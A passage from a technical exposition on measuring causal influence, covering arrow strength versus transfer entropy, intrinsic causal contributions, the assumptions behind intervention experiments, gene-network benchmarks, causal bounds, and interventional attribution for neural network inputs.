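log [P(y | x, z) / P_cut(y | z)] = log [P(y | x, z) / P(y | z)] + log [P(y | z) / P_cut(y | z)].

Averaging both sides over the original distribution gives

C(X → Y) = I(X; Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P_cut(Y | Z) ).

The relative entropy on the right is never negative, so the strength is at least the conditional mutual information, as condition 4 requires. If X and Z are independent, X has the same distribution for every value of Z. Drawing X from its own distribution, as the cut does, then leaves P(Y | Z) unchanged, and the relative entropy is zero.

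The sensors in the rain program are not independent. To find the strength of W's arrow, treat X as the program's other input:

- Someone who knows X can guess W correctly 82% of the time. Learning W removes the remaining uncertainty about the output, so I(W; Y | X) is 0.68 bits.
- The output agrees with X 82% of the time before the cut and 50% of the time after it. The relative entropy from (0.82, 0.18) to a fair coin is 0.32 bits.

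These add up to the full 1 bit. The 0.32 bits are the part of W's influence that conditional mutual information leaves out because X contains the same information.

The conditional mutual information is the error an analyst makes by ignoring the arrow from W and predicting the output from X using the observed frequencies. That analyst would be right 82% of the time, because in the real system W still reaches the program and still tends to agree with X. Cutting the arrow also destroys this agreement, so it produces a larger error than ignoring the arrow.

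Arrow strength averages over the combinations of causes that occur in the undisturbed system. *Quantifying causal influences* rejects the alternative of randomising X independently of Z and measuring the conditional mutual information in the disturbed system, because the result can be smaller than the dependence the arrow already produces. For example, let X consist of ten random message bits and a control bit that is 1 half the time, and let Z always equal the control bit. Y copies the message when Z and the control bit are both 1, and is random otherwise. In the undisturbed system, the message gets through half the time, an average of 5 bits, and arrow strength is also 5 bits. Randomising X breaks the match between Z and the control bit, so the message gets through only a quarter of the time and the alternative measure gives 2.5 bits.

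### Transfer entropy and series that copy each other

The difference between ignoring and cutting an arrow matters most for variables recorded over time, such as the activity of two brain regions. The economist Clive Granger's test from 1969 checks whether the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures that improvement in bits:

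TE(X → Y) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y).

Ay and Polani, who proposed information flow, found a case in which transfer entropy fails. Suppose that at each step Y copies the previous value of X, and X copies the previous value of Y. X and Y both start at 0 or both start at 1, with equal probability. Y's own past then predicts its next value perfectly, so X's past adds nothing. The transfer entropy is therefore zero in both directions, even though each series copies the other. Cutting the arrow from X to the next value of Y makes that value 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the past, so the arrow's strength is 1 bit.

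The example is somewhat unfair to transfer entropy, as *Quantifying causal influences* concedes, because no amount of passive observation could show how these two series influence each other. Occasional copying errors remove this excuse. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, and H(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p, then

TE = H(2ε(1 − ε)) − H(ε) and C = 1 − H(ε).

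| Copies that are correct | Transfer entropy | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

As the copying becomes more reliable, X controls Y more closely, but the transfer entropy falls. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) explains cutting the link as a correction for cases where a series' past predicts its present well without causing it. Here Y's value two steps ago predicts its present value well, but only because X passed it on.

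Neuroscientists have run into this problem. In *TranCIT*, Nouri, Shao and Safavi (2025) present software that applies a time-varying form of arrow strength to brief events in brain recordings. They reproduced an earlier simulation in which one oscillating signal drives another. When the driver's noise was briefly lowered, the two signals became more synchronised. The link between them had not changed, but the transfer entropy dropped towards zero, while the arrow strength stayed high.

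Nouri and colleagues also use a variant for events that shift the average level of the driving signal. After cutting the link, they replace the missing input with the driving signal's values from a quiet period before the event, so the result includes the effect of the shift. They applied this variant to recordings from CA3 and CA1, two parts of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They found the expected brief influence of CA3 on CA1, but only when they lined up the recordings by events in CA3, the presumed cause. Lining them up by events in CA1 hid the influence, because selecting cases by their effect biases the sample.

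### When strengths do not add up

The strengths of arrows into different variables add up. If n variables are each an exact copy of one fair coin, the n arrows from the coin have a combined strength of n bits, even though the coin contains only 1 bit of information. The strengths of arrows into the same variable may not add up.

In a repetition code, a sender transmits 2k + 1 copies of one bit and the receiver takes the majority value. Any k or fewer links have a strength of zero, because cutting them leaves at least k + 1 copies intact, which still form a majority. All the links together have a strength of 1 bit. With three copies, any two links have a strength of log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, because the receiver gets the wrong bit only if both random replacements are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time.

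An experimenter who cut the links one at a time would therefore find that none of them mattered. The measure is correct about each link, since the system works as well without it, but finding their joint influence requires cutting several at once. Backup components inside language models create the same difficulty.

The exclusive-or shows the opposite pattern. Cutting either input, or both, makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the inputs are. The two arrows therefore have a strength of 1 bit each and 1 bit together, so adding their separate strengths would count the same effect twice.

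This remains true when one input is an exact copy of the other, so that the inputs never differ and the output is always 0. Information flow with Z held fixed is zero if Z is the original and X the copy. The conditional mutual information is also zero. The arrow from X still has a strength of 1 bit, because cutting it makes the output random. *Quantifying causal influences* defends this result by arguing that the gate could not always output 0 without the link.

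That is a good defence if the aim is to find out what keeps the system working. But the output never varies, so someone who wants to explain its variation has nothing to explain and might reasonably object to a strength of 1 bit. The number measures how much disorder the cut would introduce. It also depends on how the gate responds when its inputs differ, which can't be learned by passively observing this system.

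Cutting also gives no general measure of one variable's total influence on another through intermediate steps. Suppose that X is a fair coin, M copies it perfectly and Y copies M correctly only 60% of the time. X and Y share only 0.03 bits of information. Cutting both arrows in the chain gives a strength of 1.03 bits, but nearly all of it comes from the link between X and M, so it is a poor measure of X's influence on Y.

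Schamberg and colleagues object that the effects of different paths can also cancel. A contraceptive pill might raise the risk of blood clots directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. If the two effects balanced exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk, and any sensible measure of total effect would be zero. But a set of arrows containing both routes cannot have zero strength, because under condition 5 each route would then have zero strength too.

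They also argue that arrow strength, like information flow, does not answer a clear causal question. This seems too harsh, because arrow strength does answer a question about damage, namely how far the system's behaviour would move if this link carried random values. Few doctors or policymakers would ask that question, though.

### Estimating the strength from data

For linear relationships with bell-shaped noise, the strength has a simple formula. If Y = bX + cZ + noise, then

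C(X → Y) = ½ log₂ (1 + b² Var(X) / σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The strength grows with the coefficient b and with the spread of X, and shrinks as the noise grows. The coefficient c has no effect on it. The formula for conditional mutual information is the same except that it replaces Var(X) with the variance that X has left once Z is known. This is why transfer entropy collapses when two signals synchronise: each signal's past leaves almost no uncertainty about the other's.

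The formula applies to an example in DoWhy's *Direct Effect*, a guide to an open-source Python library for causal analysis. Z and the noise terms each have a variance of 1, X = 2Z + noise, and Y = 3X + 4Z + noise. X therefore has a variance of 5, and its arrow to Y has a strength of ½ log₂ 46 = 2.76 bits. The conditional mutual information is only 1.66 bits. The arrow from Z to Y has a larger coefficient but a strength of only 2.04 bits, because Z varies less than X.

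In general one has to estimate the strength from samples, and *Quantifying causal influences* gives a procedure based on shuffling:

1. Fit an equation for Y in terms of X, Z and noise, and work out the noise value in each row of the data.
2. Shuffle the column of X values among the rows.
3. Recalculate Y in each row from the original Z, the original noise and the shuffled X.
4. Put the original X column back, and estimate the relative entropy from the real rows to the recalculated ones.

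Shuffling works because, in a large sample, a randomly reordered column behaves like an independent copy of X. Shuffling also keeps the frequency of each value the same. The real and recalculated rows should come from separate halves of the data. For time series, one can shuffle across repeated recordings of the same moment, or across widely separated stretches of a single recording if its statistical properties stay constant.

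In simulations, this kind of estimate had larger errors when the causes almost determined the effect. This is because, in the linear formula, the strength becomes infinite as the noise approaches zero, so the same small error in estimating the noise changes the result more when there is less noise. Estimating the noise's standard deviation as 0.02 when it is 0.01 can lower the result by almost one bit, whereas estimating it as 1.01 when it is 1 lowers the result by at most 0.014 bits.

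For numerical outcomes, DoWhy by default reports a change in variance instead of relative entropy. In the example above, with 1,000 simulated rows, it reports 41.3 for the arrow from X and 14.7 for the arrow from Z. The equations imply that cutting the arrow from X raises the variance around the value that Y's intact causes predict from 1 to 46, an increase of 45, which is close to the reported 41.3. The guide describes the reported figures as increases in the variance of Y, but Y's total variance would fall from 110 to 62 after this cut, because X and Z normally push Y in the same direction.

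The choice of unit also changes how the arrows compare. X's arrow is 2.8 times as strong as Z's in the reported variances, but 1.35 times as strong in bits. Measured by the change in Y's mean, both strengths are close to zero, because cutting either arrow leaves the mean at zero.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Janzing and his co-authors accept that the right measure depends on its purpose, and don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their conditions. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) points out a similar situation in statistics, where independence has one universal definition but dependence has many measures, such as correlation for linear relationships and mutual information for general ones.

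Arrow strength describes a link in a particular population, so it is a poor measure of a fixed property of a mechanism. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies it to broad concepts inferred from social surveys. Economic hardship and demographic characteristics both had strong estimated influences on cultural conservatism, but these influences varied substantially between countries. Hardship could affect attitudes more in some countries, or it could just vary more there, since arrow strength depends on Var(X) as well as b.

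The strength also depends on which variables the graph includes. Suppose Y is an encrypted version of a message bit X, computed as the exclusive-or of X and a random key bit. If the graph treats the key as unobserved noise, X and Y share no information, and condition 2 gives the arrow zero strength. If the graph includes the key as a second cause, the strength is 1 bit.

### What a variable adds to what it inherits

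Because the measure is local, it gives a variable that only passes on information as much credit as one that creates it, which makes it a poor fit for some purposes. In the rain program, the arrow from W to the output has a strength of 1 bit, although most of the information in W comes from the weather.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, by Janzing and colleagues at Amazon, proposes a measure that separates the influence a variable adds from the influence it inherits from its causes. In one example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. If B had arrived on time, C might have too, so B has a large influence in the usual sense. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it added to the one it inherited from A. This is probably the more useful number for a railway manager deciding which train's operation to improve.

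The method expresses the target as a function of only the independent noise at each variable. Each variable's contribution is how much knowing its noise reduces uncertainty about the target, measured as either entropy or variance. The reduction depends on which noise terms one already knows, so the method averages it over every order in which one could learn them. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The contributions add up to the target's total uncertainty.

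In the rain program, the noise at Z decides whether it rained and the noise at W decides whether the sensor makes an error. Their contributions to the output are as follows:

| What one learns first | Contribution of Z | Contribution of W |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it rained | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Whether W made an error | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average | 0.77 bits | 0.23 bits |

Knowing only that the sensor made an error gives no information about its reading, because rain and no rain are equally likely. X contributes nothing, and neither does the output, because it copies W exactly. If W were a perfect copy of Z, W would also contribute nothing, but the strength of its arrow would still be 1 bit.

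The contribution can be interpreted as an experiment. An ordinary intervention sets W to a chosen value regardless of the weather. In a structure-preserving intervention, the experimenter first checks whether it rained, then sets W to agree with the weather with probability 0.9, using a fresh random number in place of the sensor's noise. This leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged, so any dependence between the fresh random number and the output must come from what W adds.

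Intrinsic contributions depend on which upstream variables the graph includes. If an analyst leaves out Z and treats W as a starting point, W's contribution rises from 0.23 bits to the full 1 bit. The strength of W's arrow stays at 1 bit in both graphs, as locality requires. In another example from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, three authors each add a section to a document and pass it on. A reader who sees only the last author's version might credit that author with the whole text.

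They also depend on the equations behind the data, and even a complete record of the variables may not be enough to determine which equations are correct. In the encryption example with an unobserved key, the message X contributes 0.5 bits to the encrypted text Y. If Y were a coin toss that ignored the message, the contribution would be zero, but the records of X and Y would look the same. Janzing and his colleagues defend giving the two cases different values, because the message helps produce the encrypted text and anyone with the key could recover the message.

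The right notion of influence depends on the purpose. The driver of a van carrying a bank's cash could steal it, so the driver has a large influence on the bank's revenue if we consider everything the driver could do. An economist explaining how revenue varies from year to year would count the driver only if such thefts happened often enough to matter. But if the last of the three authors noticed a mistake in an earlier section and left it in, the others might fairly blame that author too, because leaving the text unchanged was also a choice.

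## What must be assumed to estimate strength from intervention data

The calculations so far used the known equations of a small program. A researcher who has only an experiment's records has to make assumptions about how the experiment worked. If one of these assumptions is false, the estimate can be wrong even if it is precise.

### What a clean experiment requires

An intervention has to be well defined, meaning that "setting X to x" describes one specific change. Biologists can silence a gene with a knockout, which suppresses it fully, or a knockdown, which suppresses it partially. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) class the knockout as a "hard" intervention because it cuts the gene off from whatever normally controls it. A knockdown is "soft" because the gene still responds to its usual causes. If a knockdown lowers a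 gene's activity by 30% in some cells and 90% in others, the average response is not the effect of any one setting.

The choice of setting must also be independent of the outcome's other causes. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, use the example of insulin. The type of diabetes a patient has affects both the prescribed dose and the response to it, so pooled records can wrongly suggest that insulin raises blood sugar. Assigning doses at random would break the link between type and dose. Without random assignment, an analyst who knows each patient's type U can compare doses within types and weight the results by how common each type is:

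P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(u) P(Y | x, u).

If nobody recorded the types, an analyst can sometimes infer them from patterns in the data, but only under further assumptions about how the types differ.

The within-group comparison needs coverage, meaning that every relevant combination of values must occur in the data. In the rain example, sensor X wrongly reads 0 on 10% of rainy nights, so an analyst who knows the weather can compare rainy nights with different readings. If X never made an error, no rainy night would have X = 0, however many records were collected. Rare combinations cause a milder problem, which proofs of identifiability usually don't address because they assume unlimited data. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) propose a more practical test in *Computational Identifiability*. They count a quantity as identifiable if some estimator gets within a chosen error, with a chosen probability,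 from a finite sample. Whether a quantity passes this test depends on which causal models the analyst considers plausible beforehand.

The intervention must have no side effects. Every variable that the experimenter did not set should keep its usual relation to its direct causes, a condition that Sood and Shah call invariance. Suppose a technician sets sensor X to 1 by spraying the roof with water, which also wets sensor W. The program then outputs 1 every time, up from half the time, and the experimenter wrongly attributes an effect of 0.5 to X. Choosing the nights at random would not help, because the water reaches W whenever the technician sprays.

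Finally, treating one unit must not change the outcome of another. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) note in *CausalBench*, a benchmark built on gene experiments, that cells in the same batch may influence one another. Suppose that silencing a gene lowers the activity of a second gene by 10 units in the treated cells, and that signals from those cells lower it by 4 units in their untreated neighbours. Comparing treated with untreated cells would then give an estimated drop of 6 units instead of 10.

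### Combinations that never occur

Estimating arrow strength requires more from the data than estimating the average causal effect. Cutting the arrow gives Y an independent draw of X, so the calculation uses Y's response to every pairing of a value of X with a value of the other causes, including pairings that never happen. In the exclusive-or gate whose inputs always agree, for example, the calculation uses the gate's output when the inputs differ.

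The missing responses can make a large difference. Suppose that the two rain sensors never disagree and that the program's output always matches their shared reading. At least three programs fit these records:

| Program | Strength of the arrow from X |
|---|---|
| Outputs W | 0 bits |
| Outputs 1 only when both sensors read 1 | 0.5 bits |
| Outputs X | 1 bit |

The shuffling procedure from the previous section would still produce a number here, because the equation it fits gives an output for any inputs. That number would depend on the kind of equation the analyst chose. An experiment that set X at random, left W alone and recorded both would create the missing combinations.

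### Disturbing one variable at a time

Many experiments disturb each variable in turn and record all the others, so an analyst can compare each variable's distribution with and without the disturbance. This comparison is informative under an assumption that Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024) call interventional faithfulness in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*. The assumption holds if disturbing variable i shifts the distribution of variable j by more than a threshold ε exactly when a chain of arrows leads from i to j.

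They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it takes account of how far apart the values are. Moving every prediction from 20 to 30 degrees gives a distance of 10, and moving them to 20.1 gives 0.1. For a yes-or-no variable, the distance is the difference in the probability of "yes". In the rain example the distances are:

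| Disturbance | Shift in Z | Shift in X | Shift in W | Shift in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Z to 1 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Set X to 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Set W to 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| Set Y to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

With a threshold of 0.3, the table shows that Z comes before the other three variables and that W comes before Y. It doesn't show whether Z affects Y only through W or also directly.

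The intervention has to change how often the variable takes each value. If the experimenter replaced W with the toss of a fair coin, the output would still equal 1 in half of cases, so its distribution would not change, even though W determines the output. The coin toss is a counterexample to what one of the paper's lemmas implies, that an intervention covering every possible value is enough when every chain of arrows carries an effect.

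Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou look for a causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Their algorithm, Intersort, first draws arrows for the largest shifts, skipping any that would create a loop. It then moves variables up or down the resulting list as long as this improves a score that rewards shifts in later variables when earlier ones are disturbed. If the experimenter has disturbed every variable and interventional faithfulness holds, the best-scoring list is a causal order.

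When each of d variables is disturbed only with probability p, some arrows may point backwards. For random graphs, the expected number of backwards arrows is at most d(1 − p)²/p, even if disturbances visibly shift only the variables they affect directly. With 30 variables, this limit is 15 when p is 0.5 and 2.5 when p is 0.75.

The three researchers tested Intersort on simulated systems of 30 variables, with 5,000 undisturbed samples and 100 samples for each intervention. They set ε to 0.3, or to 0.5 for simulated gene data. Intersort ordered the variables better than four existing methods in almost every setting. In the exceptions, where only a quarter or half of the variables had been disturbed, a method designed for linear relationships did better on linear data, and one based on neural networks did better on data that neural networks had generated.

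### The CausalBench gene experiments

CausalBench applies the same comparison to real cells. It uses two sets of experiments, one on the leukaemia cell line K562 and the other on the retinal cell line RPE1. Each contains about 162,700 cells, of which about 11,000 are undisturbed. In each of the remaining cells, biologists had knocked down one gene, covering 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. A method predicts which genes influence which others, and the benchmark checks its predictions against a fifth of the data, which the method has not seen.

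Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark uses two statistical scores. One is the average Wasserstein distance over the predicted arrows, which is high if disturbing the supposed causes strongly shifts the supposed effects. The other is the false omission rate, which is the share of gene pairs left unconnected in the predicted network for which a statistical test still finds a shift. Predicting only a few strong arrows improves the average distance but worsens the omission rate. The test has a 5% threshold, so even a perfect network would have an omission rate of about 5%.

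On the benchmark, methods using intervention data did no better than methods using only undisturbed cells, contrary to what simulations had suggested. Part of the reason was that most methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the benchmark ran them on separate groups of genes. If two genes in one group have a common cause in another group, that cause becomes a hidden confounder.

The team also kept only interventions that altered the activity of at least 50 genes and reduced the target's own activity by at least 30% where the team could measure it. The 30% rule helps ensure that the intervention took place. The 50-gene rule selects genes with widespread effects, so the average shifts in the benchmark probably overstate those of a typical gene.

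Neither score distinguishes direct from indirect influence. In the rain example, a predicted arrow from Z to the output would score 0.4, the same as the arrow from Z to W, although Z affects the output only through W.

Sprengel and Velten (2026) extended this work in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, testing six methods on simulated data and on 221 genes in melanoma cells. In a simulation with 10 genes and no measurement noise, the two best causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy, while ranking pairs of genes by the difference in mean activity scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, this ranking did best.

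It also scored highest on the real cells, but that result is partly circular, because the method picks the pairs with the largest shifts and larger shifts score higher. The disagreement between methods is more worrying, since on all 221 genes, no two predicted networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

### When effects cancel

Comparing distributions can miss a strong influence altogether if a variable affects another by two routes that cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues describe a gene A that affects gene C directly and also through gene B. For example, suppose

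B = 2A + noise and C = 3B − 6A + noise.

Raising A by one unit raises B by 2, which raises C by 6, but raising A also directly lowers C by 6. C therefore has the same distribution whatever the value of A, and the Wasserstein distance is zero. If A and the noise terms each have a variance of 1, the arrow from A to C still has a strength of ½ log₂ 37 = 2.6 bits.

The causal order can still be recovered in this example, because disturbing A shifts B and disturbing B shifts C. But an analyst would see no sign of the direct arrow from A to C. Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou also consider a weaker assumption, meant to allow for cancelling paths, that requires only direct effects to be visible. That assumption fails here too, because the hidden effect is direct.

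Researchers disagree about how often such cancellation occurs. If a linear system's coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range, exact cancellation has probability zero. Mazaheri and colleagues reply that coefficients shaped by evolution or engineering are not random. Many biochemical systems have backup pathways that keep an important quantity stable, and a good thermostat makes indoor temperature almost independent of the weather. Approximate cancellation can also hide an effect, since any shift smaller than ε goes unnoticed.

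The remedy is to hold B fixed while disturbing A. C then falls by 6 for each unit of A. Mazaheri and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Disturb each variable alone and record which others shift, which is enough to work out what lies downstream of what.
2. For each possible arrow, hold other variables fixed so as to block every indirect route, then disturb the supposed cause again.
3. Delete the arrow if the supposed effect does not shift.

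Interventions need to produce a visible shift only where a single route connects two variables, or where a single route remains after blocking the others. In a linear system, this means only that no coefficient is too close to zero. The number of experiments needed grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

In simulations with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, the procedure made about four errors per graph when it could hold any number of variables fixed and each disturbance was ten times the standard deviation of the noise. When disturbances were only as large as the noise, it did no better than existing methods. On systems built to contain cancelling paths, the existing methods made 15 to 19 errors, while the new procedure recovered most of the structure. The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the new procedure could select experiments on several variables at once.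 The new procedure assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

### From single interventions to joint ones

Experiments on several variables at once quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. Twenty on-off variables have more than a million joint settings but only 40 single-variable settings. It would therefore be useful to predict the effect of a joint intervention from experiments on one variable at a time.

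Saengkyongam and Silva (2020), in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions*, prove that this is impossible in general. In their example, a hidden switch U is on with probability p. X₁ copies U, and X₂ is on when X₁ and U are both on. There are two candidate rules for the output:

- Y is on when X₁, X₂ and U are all on.
- Y is on when X₂ and U are both on.

The rules give the same results when nobody intervenes and when someone sets only one of the two variables. If someone switches X₂ on, for instance, X₁ is still on exactly when U is, so including X₁ in the rule makes no difference. The results differ only when someone switches X₁ off and X₂ on together. Y is then never on under the rule that requires X₁, and on with probability p under the other.

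Prediction becomes possible with further assumptions. Saengkyongam and Silva assume that the causal graph is known and that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. They also assume that hidden confounders act only by making the noise terms correlated. One can estimate these correlations from the single-variable experiments, then calculate their contribution to the observed outcomes and subtract it. In simulations, the method's error approached zero as the sample size grew, while ordinary regression on the pooled data stayed biased.

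Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, allow any kind of noise but restrict how causes combine. Each cause A has its own hidden confounder, and the outcome is a sum of separate contributions, one from each cause together with its confounder. For two causes, their equations imply

E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂].

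Suppose a company sells an average of 50 items a day when its social media advertising and its email campaign both happen to be running. It sells 44 when it turns on the advertising at random and the emails happen to be running, and 47 when it turns on the emails at random and the advertising happens to be running. Hidden causes that occur with the advertising account for 6 of the 50 sales, and those that occur with the emails account for 3. If the company turned on both at random, it would sell an average of 44 + 47 − 50 = 41 items a day.

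The formula fails if the advertising makes the emails more effective, because their contributions would no longer be separate. Saengkyongam and Silva's method allows such interactions but needs bell-shaped noise. Both methods also need coverage. In the example with the hidden switch, X₁ is never off while X₂ is on unless someone intervenes, so the last term of the formula would not exist.

### Bounds when the data do not settle the effect

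If the data and assumptions do not determine an effect, they may still limit it to a range. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026) explain the general method, called partial identification, in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*. This method finds the smallest and largest effects among all causal models that fit both the data and the assumptions. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

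The analyst from the first section sees only sensor X and the output Y. Both are 1 on 41% of nights, and X is 0 on half of nights. Setting X to 1 would change nothing on nights when it is already 1, so those nights contribute 0.41 to P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The analyst can't tell what the output would have been on the other nights with X at 1, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability therefore lies between 0.41 and 0.91. The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.09 and 0.59, so the analyst can conclude only that the average causal effect, which is actually 0, lies between −0.18 and 0.82.

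A range this wide doesn't even settle the sign of the effect. Narrowing it takes assumptions about the hidden confounder. Shu (2021), in *Causal Channels*, proves that observing and intervening can differ greatly only if the controlled variable X is closely tied to the confounder U. Adding up the differences over all values x and y,

Σ |P(y | x) − P(y | do(x))| ≤ δ / min P(x),

where δ = Σ |P(x, u) − P(x)P(u)| measures how far X and U are from independent, and min P(x) is the frequency of X's rarest value. In the rain example, the confounder of X and Y is the weather, Z. The left side is 1.28 and the right side is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

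Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a bound in terms of mutual information, because it implies that δ is at most √(2 ln 2 · I(X; U)) when the information is in bits. Shu's version has I/2 under the square root, which is too small. It would put the gap in the rain example at no more than 1.03.

Suppose X and the output are both binary, X takes each value half the time, and X shares at most 0.01 bits with any confounder. The observed difference in output rates is then within 0.12 of the average causal effect. This could apply to an experiment whose random assignment was slightly faulty. But nobody can measure the information X shares with an unknown confounder, so the 0.01 has to come from knowledge of how X got its values. The bound is also useless when X has a rare value. If that value occurs once in a thousand cases, the bound's right side exceeds 100, although its left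 side can never exceed 4.

Assuming a limit on the number of values the confounder can take also helps. If X and Y always match in the records and the confounder has k values, they could match as little as 1/k of the time once someone sets X. A confounder with few values cannot fully explain a close match between variables with many values. For example, suppose X and Y each have ten values, X takes them equally often, and the confounder has two values. Shu's results imply that if Y matches X more than 20% of the time at every value of X, X must have some effect on Y.

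### Which assumptions hold automatically in a neural network

Most of these difficulties disappear when the experimenter overwrites an input or an activation in a neural network. The intervention sets a specific number in a specific place and leaves every other equation unchanged. The experimenter chooses the value, so no hidden cause can influence it. Combinations of values that never arise in normal use are as easy to enter as any others, so the experimenter can get the outputs needed to calculate arrow strength. The experimenter can also set several activations at once and measure their joint effect, instead of predicting it from interventions on single activations.

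Researchers can run a model on the same input with and without the change, which reveals effects that would cancel out in an average across inputs. One run does not normally affect another, but it can if the model is an agent that saves notes or edits shared files.

Interventional faithfulness can fail in a network because the effects of two routes can cancel, as they can in a cell. Overwriting one activation may then leave the output unchanged even though the activation has a strong direct effect. An experimenter can check for this by holding other activations fixed, but cannot try every combination, because a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

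Measuring information flow or arrow strength for everyday use also still requires a representative sample of inputs.

Interventions on concepts lack several of these advantages. There are many ways to "make this request more polite", and most of them also make it longer, so a change in the model's answer might be due to the length. Randomly choosing which requests to rewrite would not separate the effect of politeness from the effect of length, just as choosing nights at random did not keep the water off sensor W.

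## The effect of each input on a neural network's output

The average effect of each input on a network's output can be identified from a representative sample of inputs. The remaining problems are how to choose a baseline to compare an input's value with, how to average over the other inputs without running the network millions of times, and how to divide an effect among several inputs that act together.

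### One input at a time

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the attribution of an input xᵢ with value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

The baseline is the average of E[Y | do(xᵢ = a)] over all values a between the input's minimum and maximum, weighting each value equally. An input's attribution is positive if its current value gives a higher average output than the baseline.

In the rain program, the output equals whatever value sensor W is set to, 1 or 0, so the baseline is 0.5. W's attribution is 0.5 when it reads 1 and −0.5 when it reads 0. These attributions differ by 1, which is the average causal effect found earlier. Sensor X's attribution is 0 for either reading.

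Many attribution methods use a fixed reference value such as zero, but zero can mean black in one image format and white in another. An averaged baseline avoids this, but if it weights all values equally, it depends on the extremes of the range. If incomes in the data run from 0 to 10 million and nearly everyone earns less than 100,000, then 99% of the baseline comes from incomes that almost nobody has. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow other choices, such as a known distribution of interventions or a meaningful reference value.

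The direct way to find E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] is to set the input to α in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. For 10,000 examples, 784 inputs and 100 settings of each input, that takes 784 million runs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Calculate the mean of every input, and the covariance of every pair of inputs, from the training data.
2. Replace the mean of xᵢ with α, and set its covariances to zero because it no longer varies. Call the resulting list of means μ.
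3. Run the network on μ and add a correction for the spread of the other inputs.
4. Repeat this for evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results, using a statistical criterion to choose its degree.
5. Average the polynomial over the input's range to get the baseline, and subtract the baseline from the polynomial's value at α.

The formula in step 3 is

E[Y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ),

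where f is the network, the sum runs over all j and k, and Hⱼₖ is the second derivative of the output with respect to inputs j and k at μ. It comes from a second-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as a quadratic function near μ. The first-order terms disappear because deviations from a mean average out to zero.

For example, suppose the output is the product abc, a and b have means of 3 and 4 and a covariance of 1, and someone sets c to 2. Then f(μ) is 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 and the correction is 2, which gives the exact answer, 26. For a network with four hidden layers that reads handwritten digits, Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated the correction by running the network at points slightly to either side of μ. This took 0.04 seconds per calculation instead of 3.04.

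The approximation can be inaccurate where a network's function bends sharply. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The second derivative of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the bend, so the correction is usually zero. If the number entering the unit is −2 half the time and 1 the other half, the unit's average output is 0.5. The approximation evaluates the unit at the mean input, −0.5, and gives 0.

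Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume smooth units, but one of their test networks, which identifies iris species, had bent units like these. The fitted curves still looked sensible. Small petals favoured one species, medium petals another and large petals a third, as in a decision tree trained on the same data.

### When inputs influence one another

The shortcut takes the means and covariances of the other inputs from data collected without intervention. This is valid only if setting one input does not change the others, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs do not cause one another, though they may have common causes.

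The assumption that inputs do not affect one another is harmless when the question is what a program does with its inputs. Typing a different age into a form does not change the years of work experience entered next to it. The assumption matters if the question is how the prediction would change for a person who really was older.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) allows inputs to influence each other and distinguishes direct from indirect effects. The direct effect is the change in output when an input changes but the inputs it influences keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but those other inputs take the values the change would have given them. The two add up to the total effect if the inputs do not interact in determining the output, but otherwise they may not. Suppose that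 B copies A and a program outputs 1 only when both are 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 then has a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 0 and a total effect of 1.

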